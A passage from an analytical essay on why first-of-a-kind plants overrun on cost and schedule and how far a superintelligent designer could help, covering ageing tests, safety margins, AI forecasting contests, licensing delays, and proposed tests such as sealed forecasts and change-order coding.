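Chaos also limits prediction, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every hour, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely allows only three more hours of accurate prediction. Engineers often need only averages, such as the drag of turbulent water in a pipe, which they can predict without following every eddy. They can also correct errors as they arise, as a thermostat does when it keeps a house warm without a weather forecast. Neither approach helps much when one small flaw ruins the result before anything can react,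 as with the collapsing fuel capsules at the National Ignition Facility.

Anything of this kind that a designer missed would probably reduce the plant's output more than it raised the construction cost, as in the RAND study.

### Ageing and the two-year test

Some facts take years to appear. Suppose a new plant needs 20 test cycles of three months each, which take five years if the owner runs them one after another. The owner also has to expose an alloy to the process liquid for two years. One test rig costs $5 million, and each cycle costs another $1 million to run.

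A designer could try to use half as many cycles or run several at once. It would learn less from parallel tests, because it couldn't use the result of one to choose the next. Suppose it wants to find the temperature at which a catalyst fails. If it runs 20 tests in sequence, each can halve the possible range, narrowing it by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. If it runs all 20 at once, they can only divide the range into 21 parts.

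| Plan | Range narrowed by a factor of | Cost, $ million | Months, if the corrosion test starts at once | Months, if it must wait for the cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cycles in sequence | 1,048,576 | 25 | 60 | 84 |
| 10 cycles in sequence | 1,024 | 15 | 30 | 54 |
| Five rounds of four cycles | 3,125 | 40 | 24 | 39 |
| All 20 cycles at once | 21 | 120 | 24 | 27 |

(The costs leave out the corrosion test.)

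If the corrosion test can start at once, halving the number of cycles saves 30 months and 10 million dollars. Running all the cycles in parallel saves 36 months but costs an extra 95 million. Running them in five rounds of four takes the same time, because the owner is waiting for the corrosion test in both plans, and costs a third as much. Once the corrosion test is what delays the opening, no further change to the cycles can bring it forward.

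The second column shows what intelligence must contribute. To learn as much from ten cycles as from 20, the designer must use theory and old data to narrow the range about a thousandfold before the first test. Few owners need to know a temperature to one part in a million, so the designer would usually have to narrow the range less than that. Jaffe and Sherburn's best model did something comparable when it matched the experts with less than half the computing time. At that ratio, the designer would need about nine cycles instead of 20, but nobody has shown that the ratio carries over from computer experiments to plants. Jaffe and Sherburn also warn that time and hardware aren't interchangeable, since only a longer run allows more rounds of learning.

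The last column applies when the corrosion test depends on the cycles, for example because they determine what will be in the liquid. Even the fastest plan then takes 27 months. A designer that could predict the liquid's composition well enough to start the corrosion test on the first day would save up to two years, more than it could save by skipping a few cycles.

A failed two-year corrosion test could double the wait. If each alloy has an even chance of passing, an owner who tests one at a time needs four years on average to find one that passes. If he tests five at once and their results are independent, he has a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding at least one within two years. When several candidates need long tests, it is better to run the tests in parallel.

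The designer could also speed up the ageing with heat. A common formula for the rate of a chemical reaction is

rate ∝ e^(−E ÷ RT)

Here T is the absolute temperature, R is a constant, and E is the energy barrier the reaction must overcome. If E is 80 kilojoules per mole, raising the temperature from 300 to 350 °C makes the reaction 3.8 times faster, so a test of a little over six months represents two years of ordinary service. But if E is actually 60, the same test represents only about 17 months. The extra heat may also start a different kind of corrosion that would never occur in the plant, or hide one that would. A designer with a better theory of corrosion could choose accelerated tests that are less likely to mislead, but it would need results from some long tests to know that the theory was right.

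Even a two-year test is short compared with a plant's life, and it won't show cracks that take five years to start. A designer might catch many such problems by looking for the earliest microscopic changes in the metal and working out where they would lead. But it couldn't check a forecast for year 30 against experience until some plant was 30 years old.

According to the *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), automated laboratories have cut some experimental cycles from months to days, but a materials discovery typically takes 10 to 20 years to become a commercial product. Much of that time goes on scaling up, testing durability and finding customers, so faster experiments shorten only part of the process.

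### Facts about the site

Intelligence helps least with the ground under a particular plant, because nobody can work out from theory where an old river left a pocket of soft clay. Suppose engineers drill every 200 metres along a line. If a weak zone 20 metres wide crosses that line, they have only a 10 percent chance of hitting it. A superintelligent designer could learn more from old maps and seismic surveys and choose better places to drill, but it would still need the drilling results.

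The designer has more influence if it can choose the site. Ground that others have already built on and surveyed may be worth a higher price. The designer could also develop a foundation that works on many kinds of soil, so the owner needs to know less about each site.

### Wide margins in place of knowledge

A foundation that suits almost any soil is an example of a margin. The engineer K. Eric Drexler based a method he calls exploratory engineering on margins, and used it in *Nanosystems* (1992) to analyse molecular machines that nobody could yet build. He relied on well-established physics and left so much room for error that the remaining uncertainties didn't matter. If the most a part can bear is somewhere between 50 and 100 units, the designer assumes 50.

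Drexler wanted to show that certain machines were possible, so it didn't matter if his versions were heavier or slower than necessary. The owner of a plant, however, has to pay for the extra weight. Suppose a vessel needs a wall 20 millimetres thick to hold the pressure, must last 20 years, and will lose between 0.1 and 1 millimetre a year to corrosion. The wall has to start at 22 millimetres if the rate is low and 40 if it is high. An owner who doesn't know the rate and wants to be safe buys about 80 percent more steel than he may need.

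Building extra capacity to cover an expected shortfall is sometimes cheaper than preventing the shortfall. Engineers often assume that the cost of a plant rises with its capacity to the power 0.6. In the RAND study, plants with at least one new step averaged 66 percent of their design capacity. To get full output at that rate, an owner would have to build the plant 1.52 times as large, which would raise the cost by about 28 percent. That would be a good bargain if the larger plant also reached 66 percent. But if the shortfall comes from a hopper that jams, the larger plant may jam too.

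Margins also multiply. If the engineers who choose the material, calculate the load and size the part each add 25 percent, the part ends up 1.25³, or 1.95, times as strong as necessary. A single, more intelligent designer who tracked all three uncertainties together could use a smaller margin, even without reducing any of them. If the errors are independent, a combined margin of about 43 percent (the square root of 25² + 25² + 25²) gives similar protection, because all three are unlikely to be at their worst at once.

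Some machines still cannot accommodate a large enough safety margin. If the last stage of a rocket weighs 10 tonnes empty and carries 4 tonnes of cargo, making the stage 40 percent heavier leaves no capacity for cargo. Reactors, fast aircraft and fusion machines often have little room for extra margin too. A margin can even do harm, since a thicker vessel wall heats less evenly and the resulting stress may crack it.

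A conservative choice of technology may be the most useful margin. The team that made 15 of its 16 predicted compounds had looked for ones stable by a wide margin, so that moderate errors in the calculation wouldn't matter. The trade-off was that it considered only a single family of compounds. A plant designer can similarly replace a new process step with two familiar ones. In RAND's equation, each new step is associated with a loss of almost 10 points of output, so a superintelligent designer might do a lot of good just by finding a way to use fewer. The owner would give up whatever the new step was supposed to improve, which in some projects is the whole reason for building.

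When the designer can't find out a fact and a full safety margin would cost too much, it can make the doubtful part easy to replace. Suppose corrosion-proof tubes cost 10 more than ordinary ones, which have a 30 percent chance of failing early. If replacing the ordinary tubes costs 40, including lost production, the expected loss is 12 and the better tubes are worth buying. If the designer lays out the plant so that replacement costs only 15, the expected loss falls to 4.5, less than the 10 saved, and the owner can risk using the ordinary tubes.

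## Could a superintelligent designer remove errors of estimation and institutional delay?

Even if the designer makes the tubes easy to replace, the owner still needs a realistic budget, a licence and a connection to the grid. A superintelligent designer might help with these too, by forecasting costs better than people do and by designing plants that regulators can review sooner and more suppliers can build. The savings would depend on whether anyone acts on its forecasts and on what the owner lets it decide.

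### AI forecasters and professionals

The best evidence on how well AI judges uncertain events comes from forecasting contests. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The choice of bots also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind the professionals.

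The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a similar result for a different test. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer models.

AI is therefore about level with the best human forecasters on questions of this kind, and a superintelligence would presumably do better. But these questions are not much like the ones a ten-year construction project raises. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives two examples from a Metaculus contest, "Who will win the upcoming Nepali elections?" and "Will the US attack Iran?" According to Metaculus, the spring 2026 round of the bot contest had 297 scored questions. Forecasting began in January and the last events came in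 May, so nobody had to look more than five months ahead.

A forecaster who answered all 297 questions got feedback on 297 forecasts, while the owner of a ten-year project learns only once how good the estimate was. Contest forecasters can also consult news reports and often opinion polls, but there may be nothing comparable for a new chemical process. A forecast hardly affects who wins an election, but a budget can affect what a plant costs, because engineers who are told they can spend 150 may well design a plant that costs 150.

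Tests of AI on construction itself are less developed. *CEQuest* (2025) uses a set of questions to test language models' knowledge of construction estimating, but it doesn't compare forecasts with final bills. *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks* (2025) uses neural networks to predict a project's time and cost from its network of tasks. This could reveal delays that spread from one task to the next, but the network leaves out any work that nobody has thought of, such as adding a purification unit.

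*Simulation-Based Validation of an Integrated 4D/5D Digital-Twin Framework for Predictive Construction Control* (2025) describes a system that links a building's digital model to its schedule and costs, and updates the forecast as work proceeds. The system forecast more accurately than fixed plans that did not allow for uncertainty. Such plans are a weak baseline, and the test was a simulation, which includes only the kinds of problems its programmers chose to model.

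In the most useful test, an AI would forecast the costs of several first-of-a-kind plants at approval, and researchers would compare its forecasts with the final costs. Nobody could have finished this test yet, because such plants take years to build and forecasting bots as good as professionals have existed for about a year at most. Researchers could instead give an AI the approval papers of plants finished long ago, but its training data may include the outcomes of the famous ones.

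### What a better forecast is worth

Besides making a reference class forecast, a superintelligent forecaster might be able to tell the cheap plants from the expensive ones.

Suppose a finished plant is worth 160 to its owner, and that half of all such plants cost 120 and half cost 240. The average cost is 180, so an owner who knows only the average never builds and gains nothing. If a forecaster could always tell whether a proposed plant would cost 120 or 240, the owner would build only the cheap ones and gain 40 on each, or 20 per proposal. A forecaster that was right 80 percent of the time would be worth 8 per proposal, because a fifth of the plants it recommended would cost 240.

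The gain depends on whether the two kinds of plant look different beforehand. If they differ only in whether a powder jams in a full-sized hopper, the forecaster may need to see the hopper filled before it can do better than the average.

### When someone wants a low estimate

A sponsor might also use the AI to hide the real cost. Suppose ten assumptions each multiply the cost of a plant, and for each one experts would accept any value within 5 percent of the best guess. Choosing the low end every time reduces an estimate of 100 to about 60 (100 × 0.95¹⁰), although no single assumption looks unreasonable.

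Human promoters can already do this, but an AI could try thousands of combinations, find a published source for every figure and prepare answers to the reviewers' questions. Depending on how its makers trained it, the AI might refuse or insist on reporting the 100 as well, but a promoter who dislikes that response can look for another AI.

An AI working for the funder would have a good chance of noticing if all ten assumptions in an estimate were low. If honest assumptions are equally likely to be high or low, and independent of each other, all ten will be low in only one of every 1,024 estimates on average. The AI could also compare each figure with the records of finished plants, which few human reviewers have time to do thoroughly.

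Even if the promoter's AI and the funder's AI were equally clever, they wouldn't cancel each other out, because the promoter's AI would know more about the project. Suppose the promoter has run a pilot plant in which the catalyst failed after four months. The funder's AI can ask for the records, and if it knows that the pilot ran, it can infer nearly as much from a refusal as from the records themselves. But a promoter who fears the result can avoid running the pilot, so that there are no records to request. The funder's remedy is to withhold the money until somebody has done the test, which any funder already has the authority to do.

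The remedy fails when the funder also wants the low figure. A minister who is set on a project and will leave office before the bills arrive loses little by ignoring a good forecast. The minister can also ask several AI systems for estimates and publish the lowest, which will tend to be too low even if each estimate is unbiased, because of the optimizer's curse.

Cheap forecasts could still make deception harder. A second opinion on a reactor's budget now takes a team of specialists and a lot of money. If an AI could produce one in an afternoon, opposition parties, newspapers and lenders could each have their own, provided they could see the engineering documents. Governments often keep those documents confidential, and a superintelligent forecaster would have no power to publish them. Norway's government seems to have reduced overruns without such an AI by making outside reviews compulsory.

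### Three degrees of authority

Institutional delay raises a similar problem, since the designer may know exactly what is holding up a plant but lack the authority to change it.

A designer that only advises can find contradictions between two firms' drawings before either firm builds anything. It can write a complete licence application and tell the owner which parts to order early, but it can't make a supplier deliver.

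If the superintelligence also chooses the design, it can avoid some of the obstacles. It might reuse a safety system that the regulator has already approved, move work from the site to a factory, or replace a part that only two firms in the world can make. If it had authority over factories, money or rules as well, it could shorten the queues themselves.

The table gives an invented example, with times in years. The application, review and construction happen in sequence. The owner requests a grid connection on the first day, so the wait for it overlaps with these steps.

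| What the designer may do | Application | Review | Construction | Grid connection | Plant opens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligent designer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Advise | 0.1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8.1 |
| Choose the design as well | 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Direct the grid company as well | 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6.1 |

The adviser writes the application in about a month, and the plant opens 11 months sooner. The designer chooses the design and has the plant ready after 6.1 years, but it then stands idle for most of a year until the grid connection is ready. Finishing the plant even sooner would only lengthen the wait. An owner who foresaw this would start construction later and save the interest, if he trusted the grid company's date.

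Designing around an obstacle can also be expensive. Only a few factories can forge the largest reactor vessels, so a designer might prefer two half-sized plants with vessels that more firms can make. If cost rises with capacity to the power 0.6, the pair will cost 32 percent more than one large plant (2 × 0.5^0.6 = 1.32). The owner would have to recover the extra cost by finishing sooner or by building enough small plants for the crews to improve. Factory-made modules don't guarantee a shorter schedule, as the builders of Vogtle discovered.

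A novel layout that halves the site labour may also take longer to license, because the regulator has never seen anything like it. A superintelligent designer that took the review into account would probably choose a less inventive plant than it could design, and that might be the right choice.

Even with full authority over its suppliers, the designer would have to wait for some things. It could pay for a second transformer factory, but building it and training its workers would take time, and the construction could itself run late.

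### Licensing and permitting so far

Current uses of AI in licensing are close to the adviser's role. Idaho National Laboratory, the US government's main laboratory for nuclear energy, announced in July 2025 that it would use Microsoft's AI to draft the engineering and safety reports that applicants need for nuclear permits and licences. The system assembles drafts from existing material, and people check them. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another government laboratory, has been developing PermitAI, a set of tools that search earlier environmental reviews and help officials sort public comments.

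These tools probably save time on writing and searching. No reactor has opened sooner because of them, but too little time has passed for that to be possible. They might lengthen the queue if applicants used them to write much longer applications while the regulator's staff read no faster. Regulators would then need their own AI and would have to decide how far to trust it.

Faster applications would also remove only part of the delay. At Vogtle the regulator took about four years to grant the licence, from 2008 to 2012, and the builders then finished about seven years late. A quicker licence would have let them start sooner, but they would still have needed to train welders and finish the drawings. AI might help more during construction, when a crew has to stop until the regulator approves a change. If the whole project is waiting for the request, preparing it in a day instead of a month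 saves nearly a month of wages and interest.

### AI's own data centres

The companies that build AI have plenty of money, strong reasons to hurry and first access to the best models. If current AI could easily remove institutional delay, one would expect these companies to have removed it from their own data centre projects.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published its annual outlook in November 2026. Under present policies, data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, roughly double the current amount, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports that 93 large AI sites would together need around 50 gigawatts, and identifies power grids as the real bottleneck. In some of the main growth markets,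 the planned data centres would together need more power than the market's current peak demand, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026).

The equipment is scarce too. *The IEA Weighs in* cites IEA lead times of two to three years for transformers, five years for gas turbines and one to two years for advanced memory chips. Manufacturers are cautious about building more factories, presumably because the boom might end before the factories had paid for themselves. A buyer with enough money could remove that worry by guaranteeing orders for ten years, but an adviser with no authority over money could not.

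Some developers have tried to avoid the grid by generating power on site. They have proposed 70 gigawatts of such plants, but only 5.6 gigawatts are under construction. The IEA expects on-site power to cost more and be less reliable, and it warns of fuel bottlenecks. Developers who choose gas turbines also have to queue for the turbines.

These limits slow the companies without stopping them. The capacity of AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. But although spending has soared, the agency's forecast for 2030 is still close to the one it made in 2025. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes this to bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains.

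Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, are also waiting for grid connections around the world, according to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. That figure may overstate real demand, because developers sometimes apply in several places for a project they will build once.

This is good evidence that money and capable AI don't remove such delays quickly. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligent designer, because the companies' models are not superintelligent and nobody has put them in charge of a grid or a turbine factory. A designer with that authority might find spare capacity in existing power lines or design a transformer that ordinary factories could make. It would still need crews to build new lines and, in most countries, the consent of people living beside them.

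### Delay that protects people

Those neighbours are a strong reason not to treat every delay as waste. Governments create some delays on purpose. A public hearing gives people near a plant time to find out what the owner intends and to object, and a safety review gives someone other than the owner time to look for mistakes. A designer that abolished both would speed up construction by removing protections for the public. Whether to do that is a political decision, and counting the months saved as an engineering gain would be misleading.

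The objection applies to some parts of a review more than others. Suppose a 36-month review consists of 20 months waiting for a free engineer, ten months of checking by engineers and six months of public comment. An AI that helped the engineers could remove most of the wait and some of the checking time without making the public less safe. The comment period is harder to shorten, because people need time to read, meet and argue however fast the AI works.

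Checking is safer if the checker is independent. Suppose a designer misses one dangerous fault in 100, and a separate reviewer misses one in ten of those that remain. Then one fault in 1,000 gets through. If the reviewer is a copy of the designer with the same blind spots, one in 100 still gets through. A government that let one superintelligent system both design and approve its reactors would save a lot of time but lose this protection, which would matter unless the system hardly ever made mistakes. The public would need evidence of that beyond the system's own assessment.

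Governments can also shorten reviews without AI. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to reconsider the model it uses to judge the risk of low doses of radiation. Supporters think the old rules were far too cautious, and opponents think the new ones will be less safe. Better science could settle part of that dispute, such as what a small dose of radiation does to the body, but people would still have to decide how much risk a town should accept for cheaper electricity.

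Delay also harms people, which defenders of slow reviews tend to overlook. While a reactor waits for its licence, a coal plant may go on polluting the air. Some delays protect nobody, as when a municipality holds up a railway until the builders pay for an unrelated road.

As a rough illustration, suppose another year of review at a plant like Hinkley Point C, where a year's delay costs about £1 billion, had a 1 percent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cost the public £50 billion. The review would save £0.5 billion on average, half of what it cost. With a 3 percent chance, it would save £1.5 billion, more than it cost. A superintelligent designer might tell which estimate was closer, and it might even find the fault in an afternoon. But the £50 billion includes a price for illness and abandoned homes, and if the owner pays for the delay while the neighbours bear the risk, they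 will probably disagree about that price.

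## Which tests would tell the three explanations apart?

Five kinds of test would help explain why new plants overrun. The table gives the result to expect from each test if one explanation accounted for most of the overruns.

| Test | Biased estimates | Institutions | Unknown physical facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed forecasts | Outsiders come much closer to the final cost than the sponsor does | Forecasts improve most when outsiders also see the contracts and licensing plans | Outsiders get the average right but can't tell which of several equally new plants will overrun |
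| A second unit | The estimate rises and the cost barely falls | The cost barely falls while rules and suppliers stay the same | The cost falls a lot and output rises |
| One design in several countries | Costs are similar but estimates differ | Costs differ even after several units | First units have the same faults everywhere, and later ones don't |
| Blind prediction contests | Independent entrants beat the plant's own designers | Entrants do well, because a contest has no regulators or suppliers | Even good simulators miss |
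| Plants designed by AI | The overrun shrinks but the cost doesn't | The plant has few faults but is still late and expensive | Faults at start-up are as common as in equally new plants that people designed |

### Sealed forecasts

In one test, outsiders forecast a plant's cost, opening date and output from the documents that existed when the owner approved it, and the forecasts stay sealed until the plant is running. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the ideal way to test a forecaster is to pose questions about future events and score the answers as the events happen.

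One good candidate is at Darlington, east of Toronto, where the utility Ontario Power Generation plans four 300-megawatt reactors of a new design, the BWRX-300. Its *Darlington New Nuclear Program Overview* (2025) budgets C$7.7 billion for the first unit and gives an opening date of October 2030. Gallier (2026) reports in *North American construction is back—smaller and faster—at OPG’s Darlington* that the builders had put the reactor's foundation in place by May 2026, so there is still time to seal a forecast. Forecasters should predict the final cost rather than the overrun, because the overrun depends on whether the baseline includes the budget's C$1.4 billion of contingency. If the builders spend exactly the full budget, the overrun will be zero against that budget and 22 percent against the budget without contingency.

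When an AI is tested on plants that are already finished, the main confounder is its memory of how they turned out. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even a partial memory inflates the score. Moving a forecast halfway from a guess made without that memory to the true outcome removes three-quarters of its squared error. In the paper's analysis, the inflation is greatest for outcomes that surprised people and that the training data covered well, which is a fair description of the famous overruns.

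Researchers usually check for this by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training data end. But by that test, four of five leading models looked contaminated on questions they couldn't have memorized, because models know more about events close to their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which tests models on economic forecasts, uses a family of models trained only on text up to fixed dates. Such a model could be tested fairly on old plants, but poor forecasts from a small model would be weak evidence about what a better forecaster could have known.

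Letting the AI search the web makes it even more likely to learn how a project turned out. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 393 forecasting questions, with Google set to return only pages from before each question opened. For 41 percent of the questions, at least one page still gave away the answer, for example in a sidebar of newer headlines. On a set of such questions, an AI's average squared error was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that leaked strong hints or the answer. (Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25.) Researchers should therefore give the AI a fixed file of approval papers instead. The file should include abandoned projects, because a forecaster who knows that every plant in the set was finished has information the owners didn't have.

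Sealed forecasts by outsiders for rejected projects would also help. If the outsiders prove accurate on the plants that owners build, researchers can compare their forecasts for the rejected plants with the sponsors' estimates. Optimism would make the sponsors' estimates too low for the rejected plants too, whereas selection would make them too high.

### A second unit by the same team

If the same team builds a second unit under the same rules and at similar prices, the fall in cost measures what the team learned from the first. In the earlier example, that is the difference between 180 and 120.

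In practice the two units usually overlap. *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared how long Vogtle's two reactors took between the same milestones and found no consistent improvement. The reactors shared a workforce, so rework on the first delayed the second. Yet the US Department of Energy put the second reactor's cost about 20 percent lower, and requests for engineering help fell by about half, so comparing dates alone can miss learning.

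Managers can also shift resources between units. Hinkley Point C's delivery director told the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report* that the project moved resources from the second unit to the first during the pandemic. That would make the team appear to have learned less than it did. Even so, a video from The Construction Index's *Accelerating construction on Hinkley Point C* (2025) says work on the second unit is 20 to 30 percent faster than on the first.

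Shared facilities can distort the comparison in the other direction. World Nuclear News' *Canada's first SMR project* gives forecasts of C$6.1 billion for Darlington's first reactor and C$4.1 billion for its fourth, a fall of about 33 percent. Roads, cooling tunnels and other shared works cost another C$1.6 billion. If an analyst included those works in the first reactor's cost, the fall would appear to be 47 percent, and the difference could be mistaken for learning by the builders.

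A cheaper second unit doesn't prove that the first one revealed physical facts, because crews also get faster at familiar work. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, Ken Hartwick of Ontario Power Generation told Canadian parliamentarians that each refurbishment of an existing Darlington reactor was costing 12 to 15 percent less than the one before. The refurbishments involved no new reactor design, yet three such reductions would lower the cost by 32 to 39 percent in total, about the fall the company forecasts for its new reactors.

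An owner could separate the effect of recorded facts from that of practice by giving the finished drawings and fault records to a new crew. If the cost stays low, most of the saving came from what the first crew wrote down. Sizewell C will be a rough version of this test, since its builders will start from Hinkley's completed design.

### One design under different institutions

Existing comparisons of EPRs and AP1000s don't separate the effect of the country from the effect of construction order. The design may also change. The World Nuclear Association says British licensing changed the EPR so much that Hinkley is in effect the first of its kind. A better comparison needs results from an early and a later series in each of two countries. According to Spangler and colleagues, three of these four results are at least partly available for the AP1000.

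| | First series | Second series |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 to 11 years | No finished plant |
| China | About 9 years | 5.3 years for the first to finish, a larger version of the design |

China's improvement is evidence that novelty caused much of the first series' delay, because the country's institutions stayed broadly the same. But the later reactors use more Chinese parts and follow simpler local building codes, so some institutional conditions changed too. Most of the later reactors were still under construction in 2025 and could still fall behind, as the first series did after a good start.

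Building a second series of reactors in the United States would help greatly to tell the explanations apart. In Spangler and colleagues' moderate scenario, the next two-reactor plant takes seven years and the fourth takes five and a half. If the next plant took about seven years, novelty would explain a large part of Vogtle's delay. If it took ten years again, despite a finished design and recently trained crews, institutions would be the better explanation.

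### Blind prediction contests

In a blind contest, teams use simulations to commit to a prediction before anyone does the physical test. Kramer, Boyce and colleagues describe three such contests at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, in *The Sandia Fracture Challenge*. In the 2012 contest, 13 teams had four months to predict how a crack would run through a notched steel plate with three holes, given a drawing and test data on the steel. Three laboratories then pulled such plates apart.

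Twelve of the 16 plates cracked along one route and four along another. Each team predicted one of these routes. Nearly all the teams predicted a force at the first crack that fell within the measured range, but few correctly predicted how far the notch would have opened by then. Only one team correctly predicted the opening at the second crack.

The crack's route depended on small errors in drilling the holes. The laboratories measured 13 plates in detail. The three whose hole spacing was closest to the drawing took the rarer route, and the other ten took the common one. The teams had only the drawing, so even with a perfect theory they couldn't have predicted which route the crack would take in a given plate. Measuring that plate's holes under a microscope could have supplied the missing information.

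In the 2014 contest, which used a titanium alloy, teams received measurements of the actual pieces and more test data, and they generally did better. In 2016 all the teams correctly predicted the crack's path through a 3D-printed steel bar with internal cavities, but only two of the 21 predictions kept the whole force curve within the measured range. *The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge* suggests that the models had matured and that teams had learned from earlier contests. The bar may also have been an easier problem, since all 19 samples cracked the same way.

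Kramer and colleagues found clerical mistakes and misread questions in the 2016 entries, so some of the errors had nothing to do with physics. A team can also get a result right by luck. If each of 13 teams has a 10 percent chance of guessing a result correctly, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.9¹³), so researchers should judge a simulation on several contests.

The main confounder is that a steel plate is far simpler than a plant. In a more useful contest, entrants would predict whether a powder will jam in a full-sized hopper, and could buy measurements at a stated price before answering. If an AI could predict the jam using only a cheap test of the powder, the jam would no longer count as something that only full-sized equipment can reveal.

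### Plants designed largely by AI

The most direct test would be to compare new kinds of plant designed by an AI with equally new plants designed by people. Before construction, the owner would register the AI's estimate, its plan of tests, and a list of unknowns, with the probability and cost of each possible surprise. Without the probabilities, an AI could list thousands of possible surprises and appear to have predicted everything.

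Suppose the surprises on the list had an expected cost of 30 and actually cost 28, but surprises not on the list cost another 40. The AI estimated the listed surprises well but missed more than half of the total cost. If that happened at plant after plant, it would support the physical explanation, at least for designers of that ability.

The main confounder in comparing AI and human designs is that owners may give the AI easier projects or supervise its projects more closely. An owner planning two equally new plants could toss a coin to decide which one the AI designs, but few owners build enough plants for the average result to be reliable. Trials with pumps, filters and small pilot units would give results sooner. Engineers will also correct the AI's drawings, and unless they record each correction, nobody will know whether a success came from the AI's design or from their changes.

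### A coding rule for change orders

In most of these tests, researchers have to sort many change orders, the written instructions that alter a builder's work and its price. It is better to ask of each order when someone could first have known the fact that prompted it, how they could have learned it, and at what cost. Sorting the orders by the event that added the cost would repeat the old argument about root causes.

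- The cost belongs to estimates if a worthwhile check before approval would have revealed the fact.
- It belongs to institutions if it came from a rule, supplier, lender or contractor and no such check would have revealed it.
- It belongs to physical facts if people could find out only by building or running the plant, or if a test would have cost more than it was likely to save.

Coders have to judge whether a check was worthwhile from what people knew at the time. Suppose boreholes cost $0.5 million and soft ground would add $20 million to the project's cost. If the chance of finding soft ground was 5 percent, the boreholes were worth $1 million on average and the owner should have drilled. If it was 1 percent, they were worth only $0.2 million, and coders should count the soft ground as a physical surprise.

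The table applies the rule to an invented log of $200 million.

| Change order | Cost, $ million | Family by proximate cause | When, how and at what cost somebody could first have known | Family by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted building | 40 | Estimates | Before approval, by checking the drawings against a list, for almost nothing | Estimates |
| Late valves | 30 | Institutions | After the order, when the factory lost its welders; no earlier check would have shown it | Institutions |
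| Re-approval after a pipe was moved | 50 | Institutions | At start-up, when the pipe shook; it took a running plant to find out | Physical facts |
| Unexpected corrosion | 60 | Physical facts | Before approval, by soaking steel in liquid from the pilot plant for six months, for 2 | Estimates |
| Soft ground | 20 | Physical facts | Before approval, with more boreholes, for 0.5 | Estimates |

Classifying by proximate cause attributes 40 of the 200 to estimates, 80 to institutions and 80 to physical facts. Classifying by the rule attributes 120, 30 and 50. The re-approval, the corrosion and the soft ground, which together make up 130 of the 200, all move to a different family.

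Reclassifying the corrosion under estimates doesn't prove that anyone was optimistic. The owner may have skipped the test to save money, or a manager may have concealed the risk. A higher estimate alone wouldn't have saved the 60 either. The log should record both possible remedies for the re-approval, a steadier pipe and a faster review.

How a fault is classified also depends on the tools available at the time. If a blind contest showed that simulators can now predict when such a pipe will shake, the same fault at the next plant would count as an estimation error. Researchers could therefore classify the faults in an old log twice, first by what the plant's engineers could have predicted and then by what a more capable designer could have predicted.

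### Agreement between coders

*Methodologies in Analyzing the Root Causes of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches* (Blickstein, Drezner and colleagues, 2012) describes how RAND's analysts trace a weapon's cost growth to its causes. They build a timeline of the programme, plot its costs year by year, and match each jump in cost to an earlier event. They then check that the event could explain the size of the jump. If a programme halves its order but the unit cost rises only 5 percent, another factor must be involved. They don't accept a revised estimate as a root cause, since people revise estimates for a reason. If a technical fault led to an extra test and the test led to a higher estimate, the fault is the root cause.

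They say there is no standard method for dividing the growth among the causes, and call their percentages a "ballpark estimate". In blind double coding, two coders classify every change order without seeing each other's answers or knowing which explanation the researchers favour. Comparing their answers would show how rough such figures are. To reduce hindsight bias, the researchers could mix in faults that might have happened but didn't, and withhold the costs from the coders.

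Some agreement will be due to chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both coders put 50 percent of the orders under estimates, 30 percent under institutions and 20 percent under physical facts, they would agree by chance on 38 percent (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 80 percent, kappa is 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. El Lahib and colleagues reported this kind of check for an AI that scored leaks on a five-point scale. The AI matched human labels exactly 76 percent of the time, and a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.85. Partial credit would not make sense for the three families because they have no natural order.

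Researchers should report how often coders agree both as a share of items and as a share of cost. If two coders of the $200 million log disagree only about the corrosion, they agree on four of the five items but on only 70 percent of the cost. One coder then attributes 25 percent of the cost to physical facts and the other attributes 55 percent, and researchers should publish both figures.

Two coders can also agree and both be wrong. A metallurgist and a contracts lawyer are less likely to overlook the same things than two metallurgists.

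### Records that researchers would need

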